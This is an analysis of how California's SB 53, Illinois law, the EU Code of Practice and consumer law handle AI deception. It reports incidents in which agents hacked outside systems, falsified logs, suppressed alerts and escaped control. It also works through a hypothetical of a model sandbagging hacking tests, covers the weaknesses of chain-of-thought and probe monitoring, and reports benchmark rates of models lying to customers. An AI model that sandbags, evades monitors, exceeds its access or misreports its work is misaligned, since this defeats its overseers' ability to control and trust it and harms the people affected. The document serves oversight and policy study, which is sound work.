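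| Incident | Deceptive technique against the developer? | Aimed at its controls or monitoring? | Outside a test designed to elicit it? | Materially increased catastrophic risk? | Report due under the clause? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face | Yes, if OpenAI relied on the faked logs | Probably | Probably | Probably | Probably, depending on the logs |
| OpenAI's agents take over the package service | Open: did they disguise their access? | Yes, if they did | Probably | Probably | Open |
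| OpenAI's model posts to GitHub | No sign of it | It escaped a control | Open | Open | Probably not |
| Anthropic's models enter three organisations' systems | No sign of it | No sign of it | Open | Open | Probably not |
| Anthropic's Mythos escapes when asked | No sign of it | Yes, on request | Mostly no | Open | No |
| OpenAI's internal agents suppress alerts | Probably | Yes | Probably | Open | Open, and the closest fit to the wording |

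Most of these cases depend on the first element. In several of the incidents that alarmed people most, agents broke rules but are not known to have tried to fool their developer. The same is true of two other reported incidents, in which OpenAI's agents hijacked a German website in May and accessed non-public data on Australian government sites in June.

### Reports that nobody can see

No report under the deception clause is publicly known. One could have been made without the public knowing, since the law keeps the reports confidential and the first annual summary is not due until 1 January 2027. Snow's answer at the hearing did not settle whether there had been one. He said that his office had briefed developers on their duties after the summer's incidents and was writing procedures for handling reports, which suggests that the system was still at an early stage seven months after the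 law took effect.

The California State Assembly's *Outcomes Review Hearing of SB 53 (Wiener) Statutes of 2025* lists a hearing on the law's results for 27 October. SB 53 does not require a developer to tell the state when it finds deceptive behaviour but decides that the behaviour does not meet the legal test. Legislators cannot easily judge the law's results without knowing about those decisions.

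There may have been many such decisions. OpenAI has acknowledged to state investigators that agents under test slipped out of its control more than 80 times, according to *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (International Business Times UK, 2026). The company counted these cases itself, and they are not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. It had publicly disclosed only 27 of them, according to the complaint as reported in the Vietnamese newspaper An ninh Thủ đô (*California kiện OpenAI vì cáo buộc vi phạm an ninh mạng*). The public therefore did not know about more than 50 of them, and outsiders cannot tell how many involved a falsified record or a suppressed alert.

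### The attorney general turns to older law

Attorney General Rob Bonta obtained the figure of 80 through an investigation he opened after the attack. His office subpoenaed OpenAI in September, according to the Los Angeles Times, or October, according to International Business Times UK. A subpoena can compel a company to produce records, a power that SB 53 does not expressly give the Office of Emergency Services. But Bonta's office says OpenAI has not answered some of its detailed questions.

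On 16 November Bonta sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court. The suit makes two claims, and neither is a direct claim for failing to report an incident under SB 53:

- **Unfair competition.** California's Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Bonta alleges that OpenAI misled people about how safely it developed and tested its models, and let its agents enter other organisations' systems without permission.
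- **Public nuisance.** This is conduct that affects a whole community or a considerable number of people. Bonta argues that unsafe testing endangered businesses, public institutions and internet users, and that this danger outweighs the social value of the tests.

According to the Associated Press, Bonta alleges in the complaint that the models "conceal and attempt to deceive monitors about their misbehavior". This is close to what the deception clause covers, but Bonta uses it to help show that OpenAI's assurances about safety were misleading. The alleged legal wrong is therefore the company's deception of the public.

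With this approach, Bonta does not have to prove that a falsified log raised the risk of 50 deaths, or that a hacking test falls outside the evaluation exclusion. He can also ask the court to change how OpenAI works. Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026) says the state wants the company to put monitoring systems and secure testing environments in place. SB 53 has no comparable requirement, so a company could report every incident on time and still repeat the same unsafe test.

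The approach also has drawbacks. The suit came four months after the attack, whereas a report under SB 53 would have been due within 15 days. Public nuisance is a broad idea that gives developers little advance notice of how much monitoring a test needs.

The penalties are modest too. Bonta is asking for $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each of the two named OpenAI companies, the total would be $400,000, less than half of SB 53's maximum for a single failure to report. The total could be much higher if the court counted misleading statements separately. The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct.

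OpenAI disputes the suit. According to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, company spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the suit appears to single OpenAI out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified, and that OpenAI had made an extensive and transparent effort to understand what went wrong. No court has ruled on the claims. Separately, 15 states have demanded transparency from the company over the attack, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*.

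OpenAI also seems to doubt that SB 53 covers this kind of event. It has asked California to amend the law so that developers must monitor models in training and testing for conduct that could breach a third party's security, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*.

The EU's AI Office would not have to prove deception in its reported investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic. If the attack counted as a serious cybersecurity breach under the Code of Practice and OpenAI learned of its models' role on 20 July, its first report was due by 25 July, even if every log was accurate. It is less clear whether the reporting duty covers a prototype that OpenAI never put on the European market.

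## What follows in law if a model fools the people testing it?

Suppose a developer gives a new frontier model 100 hacking tasks to decide how strictly to guard it. The model could solve 80 of them, but it fails 50 of those on purpose and scores 30. Nobody notices, and the developer puts the model in a lower risk tier and releases it with fewer safeguards.

A model that completely deceives its testers does not trigger a duty to report under California's deception clause or Illinois's law. California gives the developer 15 days from when it discovers an incident, and Illinois gives it 72 hours from when it learns enough to form a reasonable belief that one has occurred. Neither deadline starts if the developer does not detect the deception, so the laws' effectiveness is limited by developers' ability to detect it.

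### How developers look for deception

Developers watch what a model does in tests, read the notes it writes while it reasons, and sometimes examine its internal activity.

In a behavioural test, the developer creates a situation in which lying or breaking a rule would help the model, and records what the model does. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI built a test of whether a model given a difficult or impossible task goes beyond its authorised target. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, GPT-5.6 Sol, tested without the safeguards of the released product, did so in 48 per cent of cases, while GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began releasing in September 2026, never did.

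A score of zero does not prove the behaviour never happens. A model that misbehaves in 1 per cent of runs has about a 5 per cent chance of completing 300 runs without misbehaving.

Evaluation awareness is a bigger problem, because a model that recognises a test may behave better in it than elsewhere. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham, Edkins and colleagues asked models to tell transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use. Given one of each, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, would have picked out the test about 83 per cent of the time, compared with 92 per cent for people and 50 per cent for guessing. Gemini 2.5 Pro is now several generations old. OpenAI acknowledges in its safety documentation for Astra that evaluation awareness limits what its alignment tests can show about the model's general behaviour.

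Developers can also read a model's chain of thought, or have another program read it, for signs that the model knows it is misleading someone. This is often the best available evidence of purpose. An expert quoted in Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture alarms* (2026) said that reading the chain of thought was one of the only ways OpenAI and outside evaluators could piece together the attack on Hugging Face.

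Monitoring a model's reasoning notes works only if they reflect what the model is really doing. In 2025, several OpenAI researchers co-wrote a paper that called the method valuable but "fragile", according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI Thinks*. Results reported in early 2026 were more encouraging. OpenAI gave 13 reasoning models more than 13,000 tasks with simple instructions about how to write their notes, and the models mostly failed to follow those instructions (Bishop, 2026, *OpenAI Finds AI Reasoning Models Cant Hide Their Thinking*). A model with so little control over its notes will struggle to keep incriminating material out of them.

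Six months later, OpenAI reported a "substantial decrease" in how well it could monitor Astra's chain of thought. According to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, monitorability was significantly lower than for GPT-5.6 Sol at most output lengths. OpenAI's system card, as quoted in *Astra Is Hard to Monitor*, defines the decline as the chain of thought containing less incriminating information when the model misbehaves. OpenAI measured this both with and without giving the model an incentive to evade monitoring.

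When researchers told Astra to evade monitoring, it could sometimes sandbag undetected, according to Sify. It also sometimes got past internal monitors during sabotage tasks. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* accepts that models of this class could evade the company's monitors under adversarial conditions. But it points out that the evidence comes largely from tests in which the model was told to do so, and that Astra was less likely overall than GPT-5.6 Sol to break security and safety restrictions.

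The good test results are hard to weigh separately from the loss of monitorability, because developers read a model's notes partly to check whether its good behaviour in tests is genuine. That check is now weaker for Astra. *GPT-6 Astra*, a commentary on the system card from the forum LessWrong, questions whether some of the apparent improvements are good news. Its author also doubts OpenAI's claim that the decline in monitorability has little or nothing to do with a new design feature that lets the model do more of its computation without writing it down. Several safety experts told Fortune that they mainly feared other companies would copy the design.

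None of the three state laws requires a developer to keep its models' reasoning readable. If a design change makes that reasoning harder to read, the developer may discover less deception and so be required to report less. The change would break no rule, except perhaps a promise in the developer's own framework.

A probe is a small program that reads the numbers a model computes internally and estimates whether the model is being deceptive, without relying on the notes. In *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*, Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) tested probes on Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. When set to raise a false alarm on 1 per cent of ordinary conversations, the probes caught 95 to 99 per cent of the deceptive responses in the test scenarios. The researchers still considered the method too weak to be a robust defence.

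Even that error rate would cause trouble at scale. If a developer ran such a probe on a million responses, 100 of them deceptive, it would catch about 97 of those and raise about 10,000 false alarms, so fewer than one alarm in 100 would be real. A single alarm would hardly give the developer a reasonable belief that its model had deceived anyone, so the deadline would start only after someone had investigated.

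### Does the law reward a developer that does not look?

A developer that never investigates its alarms may never discover an incident. Legislators who want to catch careless companies often write "discovered or should have discovered", but SB 53 refers only to discovering. A court might treat a company that deliberately avoided the truth as having discovered it. A company that simply did little monitoring would probably not have to report what it missed. Illinois's standard is somewhat stricter. A company there cannot ignore the implications of facts it already has, though it does not have to gather more.

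Large developers have an indirect duty to look for deception, because they must publish and follow frameworks that describe how they identify critical safety incidents. If a company promises in its framework to monitor its internal agents and then switches the monitor off to save money, it breaks the law even if it never finds a deception. But the company decides what to promise, and smaller frontier developers do not need a framework.

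Starting the 15 days when the deception happened would not solve this, because the deadline could pass before the developer had any way of knowing about the incident. The alternative is a separate duty to monitor, which OpenAI has asked California to create for models in training and testing.

OpenAI already monitors Astra for misaligned behaviour whenever outside customers let it use tools, which OpenAI says takes significant computing power. This monitoring gives OpenAI more chances to discover reportable incidents than a competitor that doesn't do it. If neither company files a report, California cannot easily tell whether both have well-behaved models or one of them has stopped looking for incidents.

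The threat of a fine probably does little to discourage companies from checking whether their models deceive them. The clause covers few incidents, the maximum penalty is $1 million, and a company that wants reliable research has its own reasons to find out when a model falsifies results. The cost of monitoring and the risk of creating records that could be used in a lawsuit are likely to discourage them more. Still, the reporting duty adds slightly to those pressures.

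### What the evaluation exclusion keeps from the state

A developer that discovers deception may also not have to report it, because the clause excludes behaviour in evaluations designed to elicit it. Much of the documented evidence comes from such evaluations, including the findings about Astra evading monitors when instructed to.

Some of this evidence reaches the state by other routes. When a large developer releases a new frontier model, it must publish summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments, including the results and the role of outside evaluators. According to AGORA's copy of SB 53, these summaries can appear in a system card, and OpenAI disclosed the decline in monitorability in a system card. The confidential summaries about internal use may also contain test results.

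Four kinds of evidence can still go missing:

- **Tests of unreleased models.** The duty to publish starts when a developer makes a model available to others for use. Giving it to someone mainly for evaluation does not count. OpenAI never intended to release the prototype behind most of the Hugging Face attack.
- **Tests by smaller frontier developers.** They have to publish only basic facts, such as a model's release date and intended uses.
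- **Tests outside the catastrophic-risk assessment.** A research team might find that a model lies about its work without treating the result as part of that assessment.
- **Detail.** A summary can give a rate of deception without including a single transcript, so officials cannot check whether the company classified the behaviour correctly.

The exclusion exists because companies that test the most would otherwise have the most to report. Without it, a developer that ran 10,000 tests designed to provoke deception and saw it in 200 would have to assess 200 possible incidents, while a developer that ran no such tests would have none. Many of the 200 would also mean little by themselves, since the researchers had deliberately set up the conditions and could stop the test at any time.

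That reasoning is much weaker for behaviour that a test was not designed to elicit. The hacking test was designed to elicit the model's best performance, but the model failed 50 tasks on purpose, so the exclusion should not apply. If the developer later discovered that the model had underperformed to avoid restrictions, the rest of the clause would probably fit too. The model misled its developer, and the test was arguably part of the developer's controls because the developer used it to choose safeguards. A hidden ability to attack power grids or hospitals would clearly be relevant to catastrophic risk.

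A duty to report surprises might discourage some testing, since any hard test can produce them. But the duty covers only surprises that demonstrate a materially greater catastrophic risk, and California requires only a short description. The state needs to know about such a danger even if the developer found it by accident.

Companies could try to stretch the exclusion by describing their tests broadly. A developer might write in every test plan that the test is designed to elicit "deception and any other unsafe behaviour", then claim the exclusion for whatever happens. A court should look at what the tasks, instructions and scoring measured. If a hacking test awards points only for successful break-ins, nobody designed it to elicit sandbagging, even if the plan lists deception.

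### When the model fools someone outside the company

Now suppose the developer's own test was accurate and the model scored 80. The model then sandbags in a hacking test at a government institute, such as the UK's AI Security Institute, and scores 30, so officials believe the model is much less dangerous than it is.

The clause does not cover a model that deceives the institute while the developer knows the truth, because it applies only to deceptive techniques used "against the frontier developer". The developer need not report the incident to California, even if the risk is enormous. SB 53 also does not expressly require the developer to correct the institute's mistake.

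The legal position changes if the developer skipped its own hacking tests and relied on the institute's score of 30 to choose its safeguards. The model would then have misled the developer through the institute, and the clause does not require the deception to be direct. The developer could respond that a government test is the government's monitoring, not its own.

That answer would not work well for an evaluator the developer had hired, because the evaluator would be doing part of the developer's own monitoring. If deception counted only when the developer's employees ran the test, a developer could reduce its reporting duty by outsourcing its tests.

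Auditors mostly examine records, so a model would usually have to deceive them indirectly. Suppose a company has its model compile the list of safety alerts for an audit, and the model leaves out 12 alerts about itself. If staff pass the list on without noticing the omission, the model has deceived both the company and the auditor. If they notice and pass it on anyway, the company is deceiving the auditor. The same distinction applies when a model drafts a summary for a state agency.

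| Whom the model misleads | What the developer believes | Has the model deceived the developer? |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's own testers | The false result | Yes |
| An evaluator hired by the developer | The false result | Probably |
| A government institute | The false result, which it uses to choose safeguards | Arguably |
| A government institute | The truth, from its own tests | No |
| An auditor or state agency, through records the model compiled | The false records | Yes |
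| An auditor or state agency, through records the model compiled | The truth, but it sends the records anyway | No, but the company may be making a false statement |

One argument for limiting the clause to developers is that they usually have the access needed to find out that a model sandbagged. Another is that a duty covering everyone a model might mislead would extend to millions of users. But legislators could have added evaluators and regulators without covering users, and the definition of deception in the EU's Code of Practice already includes both.

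### When the company repeats its model's false result

On 4 March, the developer that believed the score of 30 publishes a report claiming that the model cannot carry out serious cyberattacks. The claim is false. SB 53 bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but the ban does not apply if the statement "was made in good faith and was reasonable under the circumstances".

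The developer must have made its claim in good faith, and the claim must have been reasonable. It acted in good faith because it believed the test result. Whether the claim was reasonable depends on how carefully the developer had tested the model and what it knew about the weaknesses of its tests. If an earlier model had sandbagged, or if this one often recognised when it was being tested, a single test with no check for sandbagging would be a poor basis for claiming that the model cannot do something. It would be much easier to defend the claim that the model did not do it in the developer's tests.

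This standard should become more demanding as evidence accumulates. OpenAI has now published findings that a model can sometimes underperform without its monitors noticing, so other developers can less easily claim that they never considered this. Unlike the reporting deadline, the good-faith exception therefore gives developers a reason to look for deception.

If the developer took reasonable care, nobody has broken the law, because the model has no legal duties and the exception protects the developer. Customers and officials still have false information about a dangerous model, and neither the ban nor the deception clause helps them until someone discovers the mistake.

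If the developer discovered the sandbagging on 1 June, it would probably have to report the incident to California by 16 June, and it could no longer repeat its claim in good faith. But the act does not expressly require it to correct the March report. The attorney general could argue that leaving the report online amounts to making the statement again. The developer could reply that it made the statement once, when it had good reason to believe it. Until someone settled that dispute, the state might know about the sandbagging from a confidential report while customers still relied on the public March report.

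In Illinois, false statements can bring the same penalties as a failure to report, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

### Would an audit test the model's honesty?

An outside auditor might find what a developer missed or chose not to look for. An earlier draft of SB 53 would have required audits starting in 2030, to give the new industry of AI auditors time to grow, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. The final act does not require them. Illinois will require large frontier developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028.

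The Illinois auditor must check compliance with "this Section", the part of the act on safety frameworks, published reports, internal-use summaries and false statements. Incident reporting is in a separate section. Law firms describe the audit's scope differently. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) refers to compliance with the act's requirements in general, while Morrison Foerster refers to its framework requirements. The statute's wording supports a scope between the two. An auditor would still have to examine how a company handles incidents, because the framework must describe this and the company must follow its framework.

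The act does not require the auditor to test a model. If a company promises in its framework to check for sandbagging before every release, the auditor has to confirm that it did so, but does not have to repeat the check. If the framework does not cover sandbagging, the company could pass its audit even if its model had sandbagged in every test.

The ban on false statements gives auditors their best reason to test the model itself. An auditor might reasonably want to do so to decide whether a company's claim that its model cannot carry out cyberattacks is misleading. The act grants access to "all materials reasonably necessary" for the audit, but does not specify whether these include the model. The company can also require the auditor to work on its premises and can restrict note-taking and copying.

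Qualified auditors may be hard to find. Latham & Watkins expects that traditional auditors may lack expertise in AI safety, while safety researchers may lack audit experience or sufficient independence. The act prohibits financial interests between the auditor and the company, and it bars payment that depends on the audit's result. The company must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it. State officials can request access to the report, but the company may redact their copy too.

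California enacted two laws on AI auditors on 9 September 2026. *SB 813* (CalMatters, 2026) gives the state's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to set criteria for recognising "independent verification organizations", auditors with demonstrated expertise in assessing AI risks. No developer has to hire one, and the office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, who wrote the law, calls it a voluntary framework.

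An earlier version of SB 813 defined an audit as an assessment of whether a model met minimum requirements for safety, efficacy, reliability or security. Under the final version, an audit covers the "internal controls, processes, or systems" needed to comply with state law. That includes a company's procedure for catching a dishonest model, but not whether the model is dishonest. A recognised auditor could still test for dishonesty if the company agreed.

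Legislators also removed a provision that would have helped developers in court. Under an early draft, if a certified model injured someone, the court would have presumed its developer had taken reasonable care unless the injured person showed otherwise. A developer could therefore have gained legal protection from a model that fooled its certifier. Under the final law, an audit is relevant evidence but does not settle the case.

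The other law regulates the auditors. From 1 January 2029, nobody may conduct an audit of this kind without registering with the state, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). Auditors may not review their own work, and anyone who was materially responsible for the audit's subject at the company in the previous 12 months may not take part. Newsom has since sped up the implementation of both laws, CalMatters reported in November.

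AB 1405 also requires auditors to describe the limits of each audit, including any material gaps in the evidence or access they had. If a company refused to let an auditor examine a model the audit was supposed to cover, the auditor would have to disclose this in the report. But the auditor gives the report to the company, and AB 1405 does not require the company to publish it.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) divides audits into four levels by how much confidence they justify. At the lower levels, auditors rely more on information from the company. They can rule out material deception by the company only at the highest level, and the two highest levels are not yet feasible.

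A deceptive model makes the auditor's job even harder, because an honest company may unknowingly hand over false results. The auditor therefore has to examine the model as well as the company's honesty. Brundage and colleagues recommend giving auditors access to model internals and training processes where the audit calls for it. They also warn that some conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks as systems change. Annual audits could easily miss a model that a company trained, used and replaced between them.

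In November 2026, a panel of four experts convened by Newsom recommended that independent auditors test AI models. It also suggested that California license auditors and consider assigning them to companies rather than letting companies choose their own. According to CalMatters, Rif Saurous of METR had told a state Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI companies. An auditor worried about its next contract might hesitate to report that a client's model is deceptive.

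Assigning auditors would reduce that pressure, but a model that recognises its developer's tests might also recognise an auditor's. An auditor could check for this by comparing the model's behaviour in tests with records of its real work. The auditor would need the company's logs and would have to establish that the model had not altered them.

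## Do these rules reach ordinary dishonesty toward users?

These rules mostly do not reach ordinary dishonesty toward users. The state frontier laws leave out almost all of it, because a model that lies to its user usually isn't deceiving its developer, and a false statement about a refund or a test result rarely makes a catastrophe more likely. The EU's Code of Practice treats some of it as a warning sign, and older consumer, contract and negligence law covers part of the rest.

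| Case | Deception clause (all three states) | State framework duty | EU Code of Practice | Other law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A research assistant invents a court decision and cites it | No: the developer is not the target, and this may be plain error | No: no link to catastrophic risk | Possible source of risk | Professional rules, if a lawyer files it |
| A chatbot praises a business plan that the user's own figures show will fail | No: the developer is not the target | No, unless the company chooses to include flattery | Possible source of risk | Usually none |
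| The hospital's coding agent claims that a safety check ran and passed | No: it deceives a customer | No: no link to catastrophic risk | Possible source of risk, if habitual | Contract or negligence, if someone suffers a loss |
| A bookkeeping agent deletes an invoice and hides the gap | No: it deceives a customer | No: no link to catastrophic risk | Possible source of risk, if habitual | Contract or negligence, if someone suffers a loss |
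| A chatbot denies being an AI | No: the developer is not the target | No: no link to catastrophic risk | Possible source of risk | Labelling rules |
| A shop's sales agent tells a customer that no refund is due, knowing that one is | No: it deceives a customer | Only if one incident could cost over $1 billion | Possible source of risk | Consumer-protection law |
| A research agent tells its developer that it ran an experiment ten times, having run it three times | Probably not: no material increase in catastrophic risk | Possibly, if the company relies on such reports for oversight | Possible source of risk, if habitual | Usually none |

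In six of the seven cases, the model misleads someone other than the developer. Even if the deception clause no longer required the developer to be the one deceived, it would not cover these cases, because they also don't meet the catastrophic-risk requirement. In the seventh case, the research agent lies to the developer, so only the risk requirement is unmet.

### How often models lie

Until 2025, many tests that companies described as honesty tests mainly measured whether a model's answers were correct, so a model could seem more honest just because it knew more. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) separated honesty from accuracy by comparing what a model says under pressure with what it says when it has no reason to lie.

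Each of the benchmark's 1,500 examples concerns a checkable fact, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5 per cent. The researchers asked the model about the fact three times in neutral terms, and added two indirect questions if the answer was yes or no. Consistent answers counted as the model's belief. In a separate conversation, the researchers gave the model a task in which the truth was inconvenient, such as drafting a press statement. A second model extracted the claim from each response, and a program compared the claims.

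A statement counted as a lie if it contradicted what the model believed. A sincere mistake counted as inaccurate but honest, and dodging the question did not count as lying.

Ren and colleagues tested 30 models. Among the ten whose rates they listed, Claude 3.7 Sonnet lied least often, in 27 per cent of examples, and Grok 2 lied most often, in 63 per cent. GPT-4o lied in 45 per cent. Across 27 models, more computing power in training tended to go with more accurate beliefs (a rank correlation of 0.87, where 1 is a perfect match) but less honesty (−0.60). These models are several generations old, so the figures are mainly of historical interest.

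The benchmark also has limits that matter for law. It counts only false statements, so a bookkeeping agent that hid a mistake by not mentioning it would pass. *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) describes the six kinds of pressure the benchmark uses, which include prompts that ask the model to produce disinformation or to continue a draft that already contains falsehoods. In those cases the user may want the false text, so the model may be helping the user deceive someone else rather than lying to the user.

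A newer test is closer to the sales agent in the table. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) introduced KnownLieBench, which gives a model a customer-service job, a company's policy and a customer's record. The model first answers a neutral question about what the customer is owed, and its later conversation with the customer counts only if that answer is correct. This rules out most cases in which the model denies a refund because it misread the policy.

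The model then talks to a simulated customer. In one version, its private instructions give it a business reason to prefer the company's outcome but do not mention lying. In another, they tell it to deny what the customer is owed and invent a reason. The cases cover eight areas, including airline refunds, security deposits, health-insurance claims and debt collection.

Across 18 models, the average rate of lying was about 24 to 25 per cent with the business incentive alone and about 69 per cent with an instruction to lie. The averages hide very large differences:

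| Model | Lies with a business incentive only | Lies when told to lie |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0–2% | 0–2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2% | 36–38% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 9–16% | 86–88% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 47–50% | 94–98% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 52–54% | 86–87% |

The ranges reflect how much the simulated customer trusted the agent at the start. Trust hardly changed how often models lied, but it did change how often customers caught the lies. Among the 11 models that lied most often, wary customers caught 72 per cent of the lies the models told without being told to, and trusting customers caught 32 per cent. Outside debt collection, the agent usually lied by inventing a policy, which a customer can check only by looking up the real one.

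The test shows that a model can know what a customer is owed and still deny it without being told to. It also shows that this is avoidable, since some models almost never did it. The figures don't estimate how often people encounter lies in daily use, because the customers were simulated, another model judged the conversations, and every conversation counted in the first column gave the model a reason to lie.

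### Ordinary dishonesty as a source of systemic risk

The Code of Practice offers the most obvious way to reach these cases. Besides deception and hallucination, its list of propensities in the Future of Life Institute's published copy includes a tendency to produce misinformation or obscure sources of information. An invented citation fits that description whether or not the model meant to mislead.

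The list also includes "lawlessness", which means acting without reasonable regard for legal duties that a person in the model's position would have. A human sales assistant is not allowed to invent a policy to avoid paying a refund, so an AI sales agent that habitually does so shows this propensity. This addition is useful because officials do not have to establish what the model believed.

But a systemic risk must be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, and lying to customers does not seem to be. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, lied in about half of its KnownLieBench conversations, while the much more capable GPT-5.5 lied in none. A provider could reasonably conclude that false refund policies are a problem of AI products in general and that the Code does not cover them.

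The provider would have a weaker case if its model were better at lying than smaller models, or if it were also dishonest when reporting on its own safety tests. The Code also treats a model's number of users as relevant to risk. A provider therefore has to consider ordinary dishonesty, but can usually explain why it does not require holding back a model.

### Theft by false pretense

According to the text in AGORA, California's definition of catastrophic risk covers theft, including "theft by false pretense". This broadly means getting someone's property by making a deliberately false statement that they rely on. An example is an agent that persuades people to pay debts they do not owe.

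The agent would have to cheat more than 10 million customers out of $100 each to pass the act's $1 billion threshold. The company could again argue that each theft was a separate incident. It might be better to count the thefts as one incident, because one faulty agent running with one set of instructions caused them all, but the act does not define "incident."

The model must also act with no meaningful human oversight. If managers reviewed samples of its calls every week and ignored the lies, the company might escape this part of the definition because there had been some supervision, however poor. Theft by false pretense also requires an intent to defraud. The act covers conduct that would be a crime if a human did it, so a court would not have to decide whether a model can commit a crime, but it would still need some way to decide what the model intended.

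Even a fraud of this size would trigger the deception clause only if the model also deceived its developer. The developer would still have to report it as harm from a catastrophic risk that had come true. Large developers' frameworks would also have to address any foreseeable risk of such a fraud. The words "false pretense" cover lying only when it causes losses comparable to a major disaster's.

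### xAI's limit on lying

A company can voluntarily include everyday honesty in its framework. xAI's *Risk Management Framework* (August 2025) did so under the heading of loss of control, requiring a model to have a dishonesty rate of less than 1 in 2 on the MASK benchmark before deployment.

That limit is lenient. Eight of the ten models whose rates Ren and colleagues listed would have met it, including some that lied in more than 40 per cent of the examples.

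xAI nevertheless released a model that missed it. Grok Code Fast 1, a coding model, had a dishonesty rate of 71.9 per cent, according to *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a critical post on the forum LessWrong. xAI explained that it did not expect people to use the model widely as a general assistant, so the result raised no serious concern. The post objects that the framework had no exception for coding models. The explanation is also weak on its merits, because a coding agent often reports on work that its user has not checked, as the hospital's agent did.

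By the time California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, xAI had replaced the earlier document with its *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025). xAI kept the same numerical limit and declared that the new framework complied with SB 53. The law requires large developers to follow their frameworks, so the attorney general could now arguably enforce a limit that xAI had chosen for itself.

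xAI would have had defences. The framework describes thresholds that the company "may utilize", and covers more than the catastrophic risks with which the act is concerned. But xAI had made the limit a condition for deployment and placed it under loss of control, which would have made it hard to dismiss as unrelated to the law.

The question did not arise with Grok 4.20 in April. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) reported a dishonesty rate of 27 per cent on a modified version of MASK, down from 43 per cent for Grok 4.

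xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026), in effect from 30 June, no longer mentions MASK or sets a maximum rate of dishonesty. It still lists deception and flattery as propensities that could worsen loss of control. It commits the company to training against them and to using unnamed benchmarks, which are much harder commitments to break than the earlier limit of a 1 in 2 dishonesty rate.

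xAI became SpaceXAI in July, according to SiliconANGLE's *SpaceXAI releases flagship Grok 4.6 model with advanced reasoning capabilities* (2026), and still publishes an honesty score. xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* gives a rate of 1.9 per cent, compared with 0.67 per cent for Grok 4.5. The company calls the test "MASK-Rectified" because it no longer counts a response as a lie if the model is obviously playing a role.

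The correction is reasonable, since playing a role is not lying, but because of it nobody can tell how much of the drop from 27 per cent came from better models and how much from different scoring. Under the new scoring, the rate nearly tripled between two models released a month apart, though it remained low.

The post's author argued on Substack that MASK has almost nothing to do with catastrophic misalignment. A model can write a misleading press release on request without having any tendency to resist its developer, and a model that planned to escape could answer every question in the benchmark honestly. The MASK limit was a poor choice as the only stated deployment criterion for loss of control. Its value as one piece of evidence among several depends on whether small lies are related to large ones.

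### Law that applies whatever the size of the risk

Consumer law can apply to deception that causes no catastrophe. In the United States, section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits unfair or deceptive acts or practices in commerce. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces it, generally considers a practice deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their decisions. The company does not have to intend the deception.

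A shop whose AI sales agent invents a refund policy would probably meet this test. The FTC would not need to know whether the model lied, misread the policy or hallucinated, because customers would be misled in the same way. This makes the law much easier to apply than one based on deception by the model, but it also means that the shop's duty is to avoid misleading customers, whatever the cause.

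The FTC has also acted against false claims about AI products. In a case that ended with a 2025 order, it objected that DoNotPay had advertised a "robot lawyer" without testing whether the service performed as well as a human lawyer. A developer could face a similar complaint if it advertised its model as truthful while its own tests showed frequent lying, though the violation would be the advertising, not the lying itself.

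Similarly, California's Consumers Legal Remedies Act prohibits businesses from misrepresenting the rights and remedies that come with a transaction, and lets consumers sue. The attorney general can also use the Unfair Competition Law, as in the suit against OpenAI. If a sales agent told the same lie to 1,000 customers and a court counted each lie as a violation, the maximum penalty would be $2.5 million, at $2,500 per violation. That is more than SB 53's maximum for one unreported critical safety incident.

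Courts and tribunals have also dealt with false statements by chatbots. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia heard the case of Jake Moffatt, who bought Air Canada tickets after a death in his family. The airline's chatbot had wrongly told him that he could claim a bereavement discount afterwards. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for what the chatbot told him. The tribunal disagreed and awarded him about C$650 in damages, because the airline had not taken reasonable care to make sure its chatbot was accurate.

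Nobody had to decide whether the chatbot was dishonest. The result would presumably have been the same if a human employee had put the mistake on the website.

A false statement alone is often not enough to win a lawsuit. In 2025 a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI after ChatGPT falsely told a journalist that the radio host Mark Walters had been accused of embezzlement. The journalist did not believe it, OpenAI had warned users about errors, and Walters did not show that the company was at fault or that he had suffered harm. If the engineer in the hospital had noticed the missing safety check before releasing the change, the hospital would likewise have had little basis for a lawsuit.

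Since January 2026, California has barred defendants that developed, modified or used an AI system from claiming in their defense that the system caused the harm autonomously. The injured person must still prove the rest of the case.

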